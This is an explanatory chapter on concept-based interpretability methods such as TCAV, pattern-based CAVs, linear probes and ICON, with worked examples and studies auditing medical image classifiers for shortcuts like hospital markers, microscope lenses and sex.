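An attribution map gives a location, whereas a concept test measures how sensitive the class score is to a named property. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a concept test called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. TCAV doesn't require retraining the model, but it needs access to the model's activations and gradients, which buyers of commercial products rarely have.

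### From example images to a score

Take the hypothesis that a text marker raises a model's pneumonia score. The test has six steps:

1. Collect one set of radiographs with the marker and another without it. Kim and colleagues usually fill the second set with random images.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations.
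4. Take the classifier's weights as a vector, v, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV. It is the normal of the boundary between the two sets, meaning that it meets the boundary at a right angle, and it points towards the images with the marker.
5. For each image x in the class of interest, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v. Here a(x) stands for the image's activations at the layer, and ∇h is the gradient of the class logit with respect to them. S(x) is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move along the CAV.
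6. Divide the number of images with a positive S(x) by the total number of images. The result is the TCAV score.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). For an image with the gradient (1, 0.5), the directional derivative is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0. Five images might give these results:

| Gradient | Directional derivative | Positive? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | Yes |
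| (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 | Yes |
| (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | No |
| (0, 2) | 0 + 1.6 = 1.6 | Yes |
| (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | Yes |

Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 1 suggests that the concept pushes the model towards the class, a score near 0 that it pushes the model away, and a score near 0.5 that it has no consistent effect.

The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so an image with a derivative of 0.2 adds as much as one with 1.6. A small change in the concept direction can also flip the sign of a small derivative and change the score. If the classifier had found the direction (0.8, 0.6), about 16 degrees from the one it did find, the derivatives would have been 1.1, −0.2, −0.2, 1.2 and 1.0, and the score would have dropped to 0.6.

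A derivative describes a very small step, so TCAV can miss the same cues as the plain gradient. In the earlier invented model, an image with a bright marker has a derivative of zero along the marker's direction, which TCAV counts as "not positive". An image without a marker has a derivative of 4. It therefore makes sense to include images that lack the cue and, if the hypothesis concerns false alarms, to test healthy patients as well as sick ones. For example, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) computed separate scores for 166 melanomas and 166 harmless lesions, including moles, in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*.

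The practitioner also has to choose a layer. Kim and colleagues found that a linear classifier could recognise colours from the activations of any layer, but recognised objects and people better in later layers. Delzer and Bender add that the choice depends on the model's architecture. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on images it hasn't seen is a useful check. If the accuracy is close to 50%, the CAV is a nearly arbitrary direction. High accuracy shows only that the layer encodes the marker.

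The last convolutional layer is a poor choice for TCAV in many networks because only averaging and a weighted sum follow it. The gradient is then the same for every image, and so is the directional derivative, which makes the TCAV score for a single CAV exactly 0 or 1. Rahman and colleagues ran the widely used Captum package with its default settings on the last layers of their networks, and 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. Such a score shows only whether the CAV and the class weights point in broadly the same direction, even though it looks decisive.

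### Ruling out chance

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of a classifier for everyday images, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test correctly rejected the concept.

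In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) use a slightly different comparison. They train CAVs to separate one random set from another, and test whether the concept's scores differ from those of these random CAVs. The random scores usually average about 0.5, but when they don't, this comparison is fairer.

An audit that tests many cues will find some significant by chance. Testing ten cues in four layers takes 40 tests, and with a threshold of 0.05, about two would pass even if the model used none of the cues. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125. Kim and colleagues divided their threshold by two.

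Passing the test is still weak evidence that the model relies on the concept. If 500 runs gave an average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error would be 0.10/√500 = 0.0045. The difference from 0.5 would be more than four standard errors, which is highly significant, although 0.52 is too close to 0.5 to matter in practice. The concept images also stay the same in every run, while the random images change. If the patients in the marker images happen to be sicker, all 500 runs will share that flaw, and a consistent score won't show that the model is responding to the marker itself.

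Collecting more random images doesn't necessarily stabilise the score. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. But if the true derivative for an image is zero, even a tiny error in the CAV makes it positive or negative, so whether the image counts towards the score remains random however large N is. The paper warns that the same test can give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another.

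Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the yes-or-no vote with a graded one. If τᵢ is the uncertainty in image i's derivative that comes from estimating the CAV, the score for m images is

(1/m) Σ Φ(Sᵢ/τᵢ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Suppose τ is 0.4 for each of the five images in the example. Their votes are then 0.99, 0.69, 0.11, 1.00 and 0.84, and the score is 0.73 instead of 0.8. Schnoor and colleagues recommend using all the example images to fit one CAV, because dividing them among several makes each CAV noisier.

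A graded vote measures how sure the practitioner can be of the derivative's sign, not the size of the effect. A derivative of 0.01 with an uncertainty of 0.001 gets a full vote. To estimate the size, the practitioner can multiply the average derivative, 0.54 in the example, by the distance that the marker typically moves the activations along the CAV. If that distance is 0.5, the marker should raise the logit by about 0.27. Unlike a TCAV score of 0.8, this estimate can be compared with the minimum effect of 0.2 in the earlier marker hypothesis, although it is only approximate because derivatives describe small steps.

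### Captions and retinas

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks where they could check its results independently. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a caption written in each picture. For one network, the caption always named the object. For each of the others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in a different share of the pictures. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network would do badly if it had learned to read the caption instead of recognising the object.

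For cabs, all four networks used mainly the object. For cucumbers, some used the caption and others the object, depending on how reliable the captions had been. The TCAV scores for "caption" and "object" closely matched these findings for both classes.

The researchers then recruited 50 people online to judge the same question from attribution maps. They used the networks trained with 0% and 100% wrong captions and made the maps with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each participant did six tasks, one for every combination of object and map type. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps and rated on a ten-point scale how important the object and the caption were to the model. Participants correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were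 right. Whenever one type of map conveyed the right answer, the other type did not.

This is strong evidence against judging a model by looking at a few maps, even when the viewer has only two cues to choose from. It is weaker evidence for TCAV, because the participants never saw TCAV scores. The researchers also knew which two concepts to test, but an auditor with a new model would not.

The team next applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (most advanced). For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors look for and low for a sign irrelevant at that stage. For grade 1, the model was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. This fits a known fault of the model, which often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). The doctor who advised the team said she would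 like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight in grade 1.

The result plausibly explains the error, but nobody removed the aneurysms from an image to see whether the grade changed. A high TCAV score also doesn't establish that a feature is legitimate. For example, the researchers' list of diagnostic concepts included scars from laser surgery, which are evidence of treatment, like a chest drain.

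### Concepts that come in degrees

Age, contrast and brightness vary continuously, unlike a marker, which is either present or absent. Dividing patients into "old" and "young" throws away information and makes the result depend on the dividing line. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) replaces the classifier with a linear regression that predicts the measured amount of the concept from the activations. Its weights form the regression concept vector, the direction in which the predicted amount rises fastest. The auditor then takes the directional derivative along this vector, as before.

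Graziani and colleagues tried this on a network that recognises breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. They measured the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei in 300 image patches from a different collection, where someone had already outlined the nuclei. The TCAV score for texture contrast was 0.75, so higher contrast tended to push the output towards "tumour". The score for texture correlation, which measures how closely neighbouring pixels resemble each other, was 0.1, so higher correlation tended to push the output away from "tumour". Pathologists also treat unusually dark nuclei as a warning sign, which makes the contrast result believable.

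They also propose a score that takes into account how well the regression fits and how much the derivatives vary:

Br = R² × (mean of the derivatives / their standard deviation)

R² is the share of the variation in the concept that the regression explains. The five derivatives in the worked example have a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so with an R² of 0.5, Br would be 0.38. (The researchers then divide all the scores by the largest one in absolute value, so that they lie between −1 and 1.)

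The R² term filters out concepts that the layer doesn't encode reliably. For one measure of nuclear shape, the Euler number, the regression was so unstable that its vector was probably a random direction. The TCAV test still gave a p-value of 0.01, which met the researchers' significance threshold, while the test on Br gave 1.0. Br doesn't measure the size of an effect, because doubling every derivative doubles both the mean and the standard deviation and leaves Br unchanged.

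### When the classifier points the wrong way

The classifier's weights can point in a different direction from the concept even if the example images are good. Suppose one activation responds equally to the marker and to the film's exposure, and a second responds only to exposure. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the exposure and detects the marker best, so the CAV is about (0.71, −0.71). But adding a marker to an image changes only the first activation, so the marker's true direction is (1, 0).

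In another model, the pneumonia logit depends only on the second activation, with gradient (0, 1). The marker has no effect on this model. The directional derivative is still −0.71 for every image, so the TCAV score is 0, which would normally suggest that the marker strongly lowers the pneumonia score.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, solve this problem by reversing the regression. They predict the activations from the concept label, instead of the label from the activations. When the concept is simply present or absent, the resulting pattern-based CAV points along the difference between the two averages:

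v ∝ (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

If exposure is similar in both sets, it cancels out of the difference, leaving a vector close to (1, 0) and a derivative close to zero. Sampling error will still make the derivative slightly positive in some runs and slightly negative in others, so the scores should average about 0.5, the expected average for a marker with no effect.

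The researchers tested this by adding timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin images and brightening 20% of the hand radiographs in one age group. Because they had added these cues themselves, they could make pairs of images that differed only in the cue, and the difference between each pair's activations gave the true direction. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than classifier-based ones in all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined. Pattern-based CAVs also gave better TCAV scores on computer-generated birds, where a single body part defined each species and the networks had to use that part. These scores showed full reliance on the part in all three networks, while scores from classifier-based CAVs did so in only one.

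Classifier-based CAVs were better at separating images with the cue from images without it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that the classifier's weights indicate where a concept can be detected, while the pattern indicates where it is. The classifier is therefore better for finding all the images with a timestamp, and the pattern is better for measuring how a timestamp affects the output.

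### Do the example images isolate the cue?

Pattern-based CAVs can't correct for a badly chosen set of examples, because the difference between the two sets' averages includes everything that differs between the sets. The workflow's third premise is that the two sets differ only in the cue.

This can easily go wrong with images from the two hospitals in the pneumonia study, where consolidation was 55.5 percentage points more common in the Mount Sinai images than in the NIH images. Suppose an auditor takes examples of a hospital marker from Mount Sinai and comparison images from NIH. If the marker adds (1, 0) to the activations and consolidation adds (0, 2), the difference between the average activations is (1, 0.555 × 2) = (1, 1.11). A model that responds only to consolidation might have the gradient (0, 1). Its derivative along this vector is positive for every image, so the marker gets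 the maximum TCAV score of 1 even though the model ignores it.

Rahman and colleagues ran into this problem with a real concept, the blue-white veil that covers some melanomas. They trained a network to distinguish the quarter of images with the highest veil scores from the quarter with the lowest, expecting it to learn to recognise veils. But the scores came from a second model, and nearly all were close to zero. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, compared with 1.22 in visible blood vessels and 1.12 in pigment network, a mesh of brown lines. The TCAV result seemed to confirm that the network was sensitive to veils. The researchers call this result circular because they had chosen the concept images using the same veil scores, so those images had the same bias as the training data.

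To correct the problem for other concepts, they paired images that differed in one concept but were as similar as possible in the other six. The paired groups differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the intended concept and by at most 0.158 in any other. But when a different model scored the same images, some of the other concepts differed by up to 0.90. Matching balances only what the labels measure, so a second set of labels is useful for checking the balance.

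They trained 16 networks on such pairs, four for each of four concepts. TCAV identified the right concept for 11 of them, but for none of the four vision transformers. Its ranking of concepts also changed a lot when they retrained a network from a different random starting point (average rank correlation 0.32). Their set-up may explain part of the failure, since they took half the scores from last layers and did not match the concept images as they had the training images. But an auditor using TCAV in the ordinary way would have the same difficulties.

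### Building a clinical concept set

The best examples are two versions of the same image, one with the cue and one without. For a text marker, the auditor can start with unmarked radiographs and paste in real markers where they normally appear. Both sets then have the same patients, lungs and scanners. Pasting may leave traces that the model can detect, so the comparison version should get a similar edit, such as a patch of background from another radiograph. Winkler and colleagues' photographs of the same moles with and without surgical ink could serve as a concept set for ink with little extra work.

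The base images should come from every site and include patients with and without the disease. This matters even for perfect pairs, because a marker may affect the activations of a healthy lung differently from those of a diseased one. A set of 200 pairs might look like this:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, portable scanner | 50 pairs | 50 pairs |
| Hospital B, portable scanner | 50 pairs | 50 pairs |

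A drain is much harder to paste in convincingly. Radiographs of one patient from just before and just after doctors remove a drain should be a better substitute, since the lung usually changes little between them compared with insertion. Pairs from before and after insertion are not a good substitute because the treatment also re-expands the lung. If no removal pairs exist, the auditor has to match different patients by disease, severity, site, scanner and age. When a cue occurs at only one hospital, the images with and without it should both come from that hospital.

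The number of images matters less than their balance. Kim and colleagues got sensible results for one everyday concept with 30 pictures from a search engine, and Nicolson and colleagues used 70 per concept for skin lesions. The main burden is the expert time needed to label the images, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes as a tradeoff for explanations that clinicians can check directly.

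The auditor can check a finished CAV for remaining flaws by sorting new images by how closely their activations align with it. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", and pinstripes came out on top, presumably because the example photographs showed men in suits. If the top radiographs for a marker CAV all show very sick patients, the set of example images needs more work. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) showed that someone can also change the result by tampering with the example images, so it is important to know where those images came from.

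### Layers, entangled concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues examined three further reasons why a TCAV score can mislead. They used ordinary photographs and Elements, a dataset they generated from coloured, textured shapes, where they knew which concepts defined each class.

The CAVs for one concept in two different layers are usually not equivalent. Many layers apply the function max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero. Adding 1 to an activation therefore raises the output by 1 if the activation is 2, by 0.5 if it is −0.5, and not at all if it is −3. A fixed step in one layer thus has different effects on different images, and no fixed step in the next layer can reproduce them all. The researchers prove that an exact match requires the computation between the layers to be linear, apart from a part that repeats with a period equal to the first CAV. This is very unlikely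 in practice.

As a result, testing two layers can give opposite answers about the same concept. To measure how often this happens, Nicolson and colleagues compute |2(p − 0.5)|, where p is the share of layers whose score is above the level for random CAVs. The result is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if six of eight are above the random level, and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of concepts in photographs, so on average more than 90% of layers agreed. But the value was 0.5 or lower in 23% of cases for Elements and 14% for photographs, so an auditor who tests a single layer runs a real risk of getting an answer that tests on other layers would contradict.

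Concepts can also become entangled in the model. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only red shapes. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" then pointed in more similar directions, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of the class definition. The network recognised every striped triangle in the test set, so the researchers think it probably did not use colour, but red could have added to the logit without changing a decision. In a hospital where most patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, those two concepts could become entangled in the same way, and better example images wouldn't separate them once the model had merged them.

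A CAV also depends on where the concept appears in the example images. When all the stripes were on the left, the CAV represented "stripes on the left". The researchers showed this by arranging the CAV's numbers in the layer's original grid and computing the length of the vector in each cell. Cells where this length is near zero contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score. Such a CAV may be what an auditor wants when testing for a marker that always appears in the upper left corner. But drains can take many paths, so a CAV built from a few similar cases could miss drains in other positions.

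They advise creating CAVs in several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, and mapping where in the image each CAV is strongest. Few of the medical papers they reviewed had done any of this.

### Rulers and dark corners in a melanoma model

They then applied their recommendations to a melanoma network with an AUC of 0.91. They tested 12 clinical concepts labelled by dermatologists and three possible shortcuts that they labelled themselves: rulers, dark corners left by a round lens opening, and black borders. For each concept, they trained 30 CAVs with different negative sets.

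| Concepts | Images without the concept | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Random | 50–65% |
| Clinical | Labelled "absent" | 60–75% |
| Possible shortcuts | Random | 80–90% |

The clinical concepts were hard to separate from random images. Replacing them with images in which experts had marked the feature as absent improved the accuracy, but it also made the CAVs of opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, more similar to each other than to those of most other concepts. This was probably because both opposites had the same "absent" images as their comparison set. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither version of the clinical CAVs was fit for use, even though many of the scores were consistent across layers and agreed with medical knowledge, so an auditor who looked only at the scores would probably have trusted them.

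The CAVs for the possible shortcuts were better. The CAV for black borders responded mainly to the top edge of the image, so the researchers randomly flipped the example images. This made the CAVs more accurate and more of the scores significant, although the black-border CAV still responded more to the top edge.

The scores suggested the model was sensitive to dark corners, but they varied so much between runs that the evidence is weak. For rulers, the score was above the random level in one layer and below it in another, and the CAVs in the two layers were about equally accurate. The test therefore couldn't show whether a ruler made this model more or less likely to report melanoma. Winkler and colleagues had answered a similar question about a commercial network much more simply, by superimposing scale bars on images and recording the new diagnoses.

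## Encoding a concept and relying on it

The workflow's fourth premise is that a response along the concept direction means the model relies on the cue. This premise can fail even when the classifier behind the CAV never makes a mistake. For example, a layer might have two activations, (opacity, marker). The first rises with the haze in the lung, and the second is 1 if the film has a text marker and 0 otherwise. If the pneumonia logit is simply the first activation, adding a marker to a radiograph never changes the model's output, even though the layer encodes the marker's presence perfectly.

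### Reading a cue from the activations

The simplest concept test is a linear probe, a linear model that an auditor fits to a layer's activations to predict the cue. The score is the probe's accuracy on new images. In the example it would be 100%, which shows that the layer encodes the cue but not that the model relies on it, because the calculation doesn't use the model's output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, so a good score doesn't show which direction the model uses, if any.

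Probe accuracy can be a misleading guide to whether a model relies on a concept. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision transformers that count objects. They replaced activations from one image with those from another and measured the effect on the output. In the middle layers, replacing the tokens at the objects' positions had a strong effect, although a probe could read the count from them only poorly. A low probe score therefore doesn't show that a model ignores a cue. In the final layer, a probe read the count accurately from those tokens, but replacing them had no effect. In language models, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, found a direction that a probe could read almost perfectly but that they could remove without changing the model's answers.

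*SHORTKIT-ML*, the software for detecting shortcuts, is mostly concerned with encoding. It works on embeddings, the lists of features that a backbone produces for each image, and looks for evidence that

I(E; A | Y) > 0

Here E is the embedding, A is an attribute such as sex, and Y is the diagnosis. I is the conditional mutual information, which is zero if the embedding carries no information about sex among patients with the same diagnosis. The formula doesn't include the model's output.

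The toolkit contains more than 20 detection methods, 13 of which its developers tested on embeddings alone. On chest radiographs from the public CheXpert dataset, six to eight of the 13 flagged sex, depending on the backbone. But three of these methods also flagged every artificial dataset that contained no signal. Of the other ten, three to five flagged sex.

The evidence for race is weaker still. Five methods flagged race with the RAD-DINO backbone on a second collection, MIMIC-CXR, but three of them always flag. A fourth, based on frequency, raised a false alarm on every signal-free dataset with 512 dimensions, and RAD-DINO's embeddings have 768, so its flag may also be false. Only the fifth, a clustering method, has neither problem. The linear probe didn't flag race for any backbone, although networks trained to predict race from radiographs can do so very well.

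This kind of audit can help a hospital choosing a backbone decide which attributes to test properly. It cannot show that a diagnosis depends on any of them, as the paper acknowledges. In the OSCAR experiments, for instance, networks encoded sex about equally well with and without a sex shortcut.

### What the gradient adds

The usual defence of TCAV is that, unlike a probe, it also measures how the output responds. This holds in the example if the CAV points along the marker alone. That direction is (0, 1) and the logit's gradient is (1, 0), so the directional derivative is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. TCAV correctly measures no response, even though the probe scores 100%.

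Now suppose the marked example images come from sicker patients. The haziest unmarked image has an opacity of 0.2, and the clearest marked image has an opacity of 0.95. Some common linear classifiers choose the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two sets. The closest marked and unmarked images are (0.95, 1) and (0.2, 0). They differ by (0.75, 1), which has length 1.25, so the CAV is (0.75, 1)/1.25 = (0.6, 0.8).

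| Direction | Accuracy in finding markers | Gap between the sets | Directional derivative | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | About 0.5 on average, given sampling error |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 100% | 1.25 | 0.6 | 1 |

The derivative along the tilted CAV is 0.6 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, the highest possible, even though the model never uses the marker. The classifier's perfect accuracy does not reveal this problem, and a pattern-based CAV would tilt too.

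Even if the CAV tilts less than 6 degrees from the marker's true direction, to (0.1, 0.995), the score is still 1, because the derivative is positive for every image, though only 0.1. If the marked images came from healthier patients, the CAV would tilt the other way and the score would be 0. The score for a cue that the model ignores can therefore depend entirely on which patients are in the example images.

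Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe's direction can tilt towards features other than the concept, even when some activations respond only to the concept and are sufficient for perfect accuracy. A classifier that maximises the gap between the two sets of images will still give weight to another feature if that feature separates the images closest to the boundary. The sets don't have to differ in that feature throughout, because a few borderline images can tilt the direction.

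The same tilt can make a follow-up check misleading. An auditor might delete the CAV's direction from the activations and see whether the output changes. In the example, an image with opacity o and marker value m would then have a first activation of 0.64o − 0.48m. For an image with an opacity of 0.5 and a marker, the logit falls from 0.5 to −0.16. The auditor would conclude that the original model relied on the marker, but only the edited model does. When Kumar and colleagues removed a concept from language classifiers that did not use it, the classifiers either began to use the concept or became less accurate.

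Matched pairs of images keep badly chosen examples from skewing a CAV, but the model itself may also have merged two concepts. Nicolson and colleagues found that when red and triangles always occurred together in the Elements dataset, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. The CAV for "red" also partly represented "not blue" and "not green", because each shape could have only one colour.

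The defence therefore holds when the CAV is built from pairs that differ only in the cue and the model keeps the cue separate from the disease. An auditor can arrange such pairs but can't easily verify that the model keeps the two separate. A high score is good reason to edit some images and measure the output, but it doesn't replace that test.

### Dividing up a layer's variance

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue that these errors arise because probes and CAVs test one concept at a time. Their method, ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts), tests the concepts together. It estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome, such as the diagnosis. The outcome serves as a proxy for signs of disease that nobody has labelled. The auditor needs images the model was not trained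 on, each labelled for every concept and the outcome.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Put the activations in a table H and the concepts and outcome in a table C, with one row per image. Scale every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find weights u for the activations and v for the concepts, both of length 1, that make the covariance between Hu and Cv as large as possible. This is partial least squares. Cv is a blend of concepts, and Hu is the activation pattern that goes with it.
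3. Subtract from each table the part that its half of the pair accounts for, and repeat the search on what is left. Stop when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
4. For each pair, rank the concepts by their squared weights in v and add them to a regression in that order. Each concept gets credit only for the variance it explains beyond the concepts already added. Statisticians call these increments sequential, or Type I, sums of squares.
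5. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs and divide by the layer's total variance.

In symbols, the share of concept k is

Imp(k) = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(H)

where ΔSSᵢₖ is the variance in the i-th activation pattern credited to concept k, and ‖γᵢ‖² converts it into variance of the whole layer. The shares and the unexplained remainder add up to 1, so an auditor can compare layers directly.

The simplest case is a single activation, such as the logit, because there is then only one pair. Suppose the logit's correlation with the disease is 0.8 and the marker's correlation with the disease is 0.7. If the model ignores the marker, the logit might still correlate with it at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, purely through the disease. The disease has the larger weight, so it enters the regression first and gets 0.8² = 0.64. The marker then adds

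(0.56 − 0.8 × 0.7)² / (1 − 0.7²) = 0

The remaining 0.36 is unexplained. A probe predicting the marker from this logit would explain 0.56² = 31% of the marker's variance, which looks like a substantial link.

The order of entry matters when the model partly uses the marker. Suppose the correlation between logit and marker is 0.70 instead of 0.56. The disease still enters first and gets 0.64, and the marker gets (0.70 − 0.56)²/0.51 = 0.04. But in a regression that includes both, the marker's weight is 0.27 and the disease's is 0.61, so the marker's influence is far from negligible. If the marker had entered first, it would have got 0.49.

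Rane and colleagues chose this rule because crediting shared variance to the strongest contributor reduces false alarms. But ICON can make a partial shortcut look trivial when the disease explains more of the variance.

### Simulations and a microscope lens

To test ICON against known answers, the researchers generated small artificial images with a simulator called ToyBrains. Of 100 concepts, 15 influenced the images. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, although 60 of them correlated with one of the 15. The researchers trained 90 networks and used the simulator's causal structure to calculate each concept's true share of a layer's variance. They then compared ICON with seven other methods: linear probes, classifier-based and pattern-based CAVs, and four standard statistical measures of a variable's importance.

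They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong.

| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The methods differed mainly in how they treated irrelevant concepts. When the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concept's estimated importance increased by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes, but at most 1.2 with ICON. ICON's error also levelled off with only about 250 labelled images.

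The comparison somewhat favours ICON because the true answer was a share of variance, which ICON estimates but probes and CAVs do not. A share of variance in a hidden layer also measures encoding. Two layers before the logit, 72% to 84% of the true importance belonged to image features that did not affect the prediction, but at the logit only 1% to 2% did. The shares at the logit are therefore the most relevant to reliance, and partial R², a measure from ordinary multiple regression, did slightly better than ICON there. Partial R² is the drop in explained variance when one concept is left out. A hospital could calculate it for a commercial product using only the product's scores and its own patient records.

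The second experiment used 24,536 images of skin lesions. The researchers inserted a microscope lens into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version of the dataset. The more often the lens appeared on melanomas, the more the network's accuracy depended on it, by up to 7.0 percentage points. ICON's share for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. These percentages are shares of only what the nine artefacts and nine diagnostic classes together explained.

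The next audit covered the network trained on images without a lens, using test images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the lens a share of less than 1% in the last two layers at every correlation. The share assigned by the linear probe grew with the correlation and reached 12%, about twice what each of the 18 variables would get if all were equal. The scores from both kinds of CAV stayed high and varied irregularly.

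A similar test used a network that did use the lens, and a timestamp that no network had seen in training. The timestamp's correlation with the lens ranged from 0.32 to 0.95. ICON again gave the timestamp a share below 1%, while pattern-based CAVs gave it about 9%. With classifier-based CAVs, its share varied between 0.5% and 11% depending on the set of test images.

These results are good evidence that ICON raises fewer false alarms, but the researchers assumed that the true importance of the lens was zero because the network had never trained on it. The network couldn't have learned the lens as a shortcut, but an unfamiliar object can still change a network's output. Comparing the network's scores on the same images with and without the lens would show whether that happened here.

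ICON might also miss a shortcut when the cue and the disease are strongly correlated in the test images. When the researchers tested whether ICON could detect reliance on the lens, the correlation between lens and melanoma in the test images was always 0.30. At 0.94, ICON could attribute most of the lens's effect to the diagnosis, even if the network really uses the lens. An auditor should therefore choose test images in which the cue and the disease are only weakly correlated, even if they were strongly correlated in the training data.

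### Sex and binge drinking in brain scans

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. One network had to distinguish people who reported binge drinking at least weekly from those who reported never doing so. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, which might suggest that heavy drinking leaves a faint trace in the brain.

In the ICON analysis, the participants' sex explained the most variance in the network's output of the 30 concepts, and binge drinking explained almost nothing more once sex was included. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave weight to binge drinking, body-mass index and past addiction as well, so it did not show whether the network had found any sign of drinking.

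The correlation between sex and binge drinking in these data was about 0.23. If the sexes and the two drinking groups were equal in size, predicting drinking from sex alone would be right (1 + 0.23)/2 = 61.5% of the time, so the network could have reached its 60.0% accuracy without detecting any effect of alcohol. The researchers then trained the same type of network on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, which removed two thirds of the advantage over chance. The retrained network is a different model, so this is only indirect evidence about the first one, but the agreement between ICON, the arithmetic and the retraining is convincing. A second type of network trained on the original data gave the same ICON result.

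Another network predicted people's age from their scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the prediction to age and less than 1% to all the other concepts combined, leaving 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status highest after age, followed by sex. We would expect employment status to rank high even if the network did not use it, because retired people are older, so a good estimate of age also predicts retirement.

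The researchers checked eight concepts that ICON or the probe had ranked highly. They selected test participants so that a concept no longer correlated with age. If the network had used the concept as a proxy for age, its error should have grown. The average error changed by at most 0.07 years, and no change was significant. They could not run this check on employment status and scan date, the top concepts on the two lists, because some combinations with age did not occur. For example, the youngest group had no retired participants.

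The second check tested whether the prediction still depended on a concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. It found a dependence for ICON's top three concepts (scan date, reaction time and alcohol use) but none for employment, sex or income, which only the probe had ranked highly. This supports ICON less strongly than it may seem, because both methods look for a link that remains after accounting for other variables, which would tend to make them agree.

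None of these calculations changes an image or an activation, so Rane and colleagues recommend confirming any concept that ICON highlights with a targeted test. ICON also assumes that the activations encode concepts linearly. If a cue has a more complicated effect, part of that effect is counted as unexplained, as are the effects of unlabelled cues. In the hidden layers of the skin networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more. An auditor can't tell from this figure whether the list of concepts is missing an important shortcut.

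### The same pattern in two models

In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, an ICML workshop paper, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) compared a vision model that had learned a shortcut with one trained without the bias. They used an automatic method to find visual patterns in the first model that might carry the shortcut, and kept example images of each pattern. These patterns predicted the label while the bias was present, but not after the data shifted.

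The researchers then used the same examples to look for the same patterns in the second model. Its activations still separated the patterns clearly, and the patterns predicted the label again when the researchers restored the bias in the data. An auditor with only a probe and biased test images could therefore have suspected both models of relying on them. In the skin experiment, too, the early layers of both the clean network and the shortcut network encoded the microscope lens, and the difference appeared only in later layers.

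Gröbner and colleagues used an intervention to connect the patterns to the first model's predictions. When they weakened the image regions that carried the shortcut, the model's reliance on it changed. They used a general benchmark for spurious correlations, so the result doesn't show how well the method would find a subtle cue in a radiograph.

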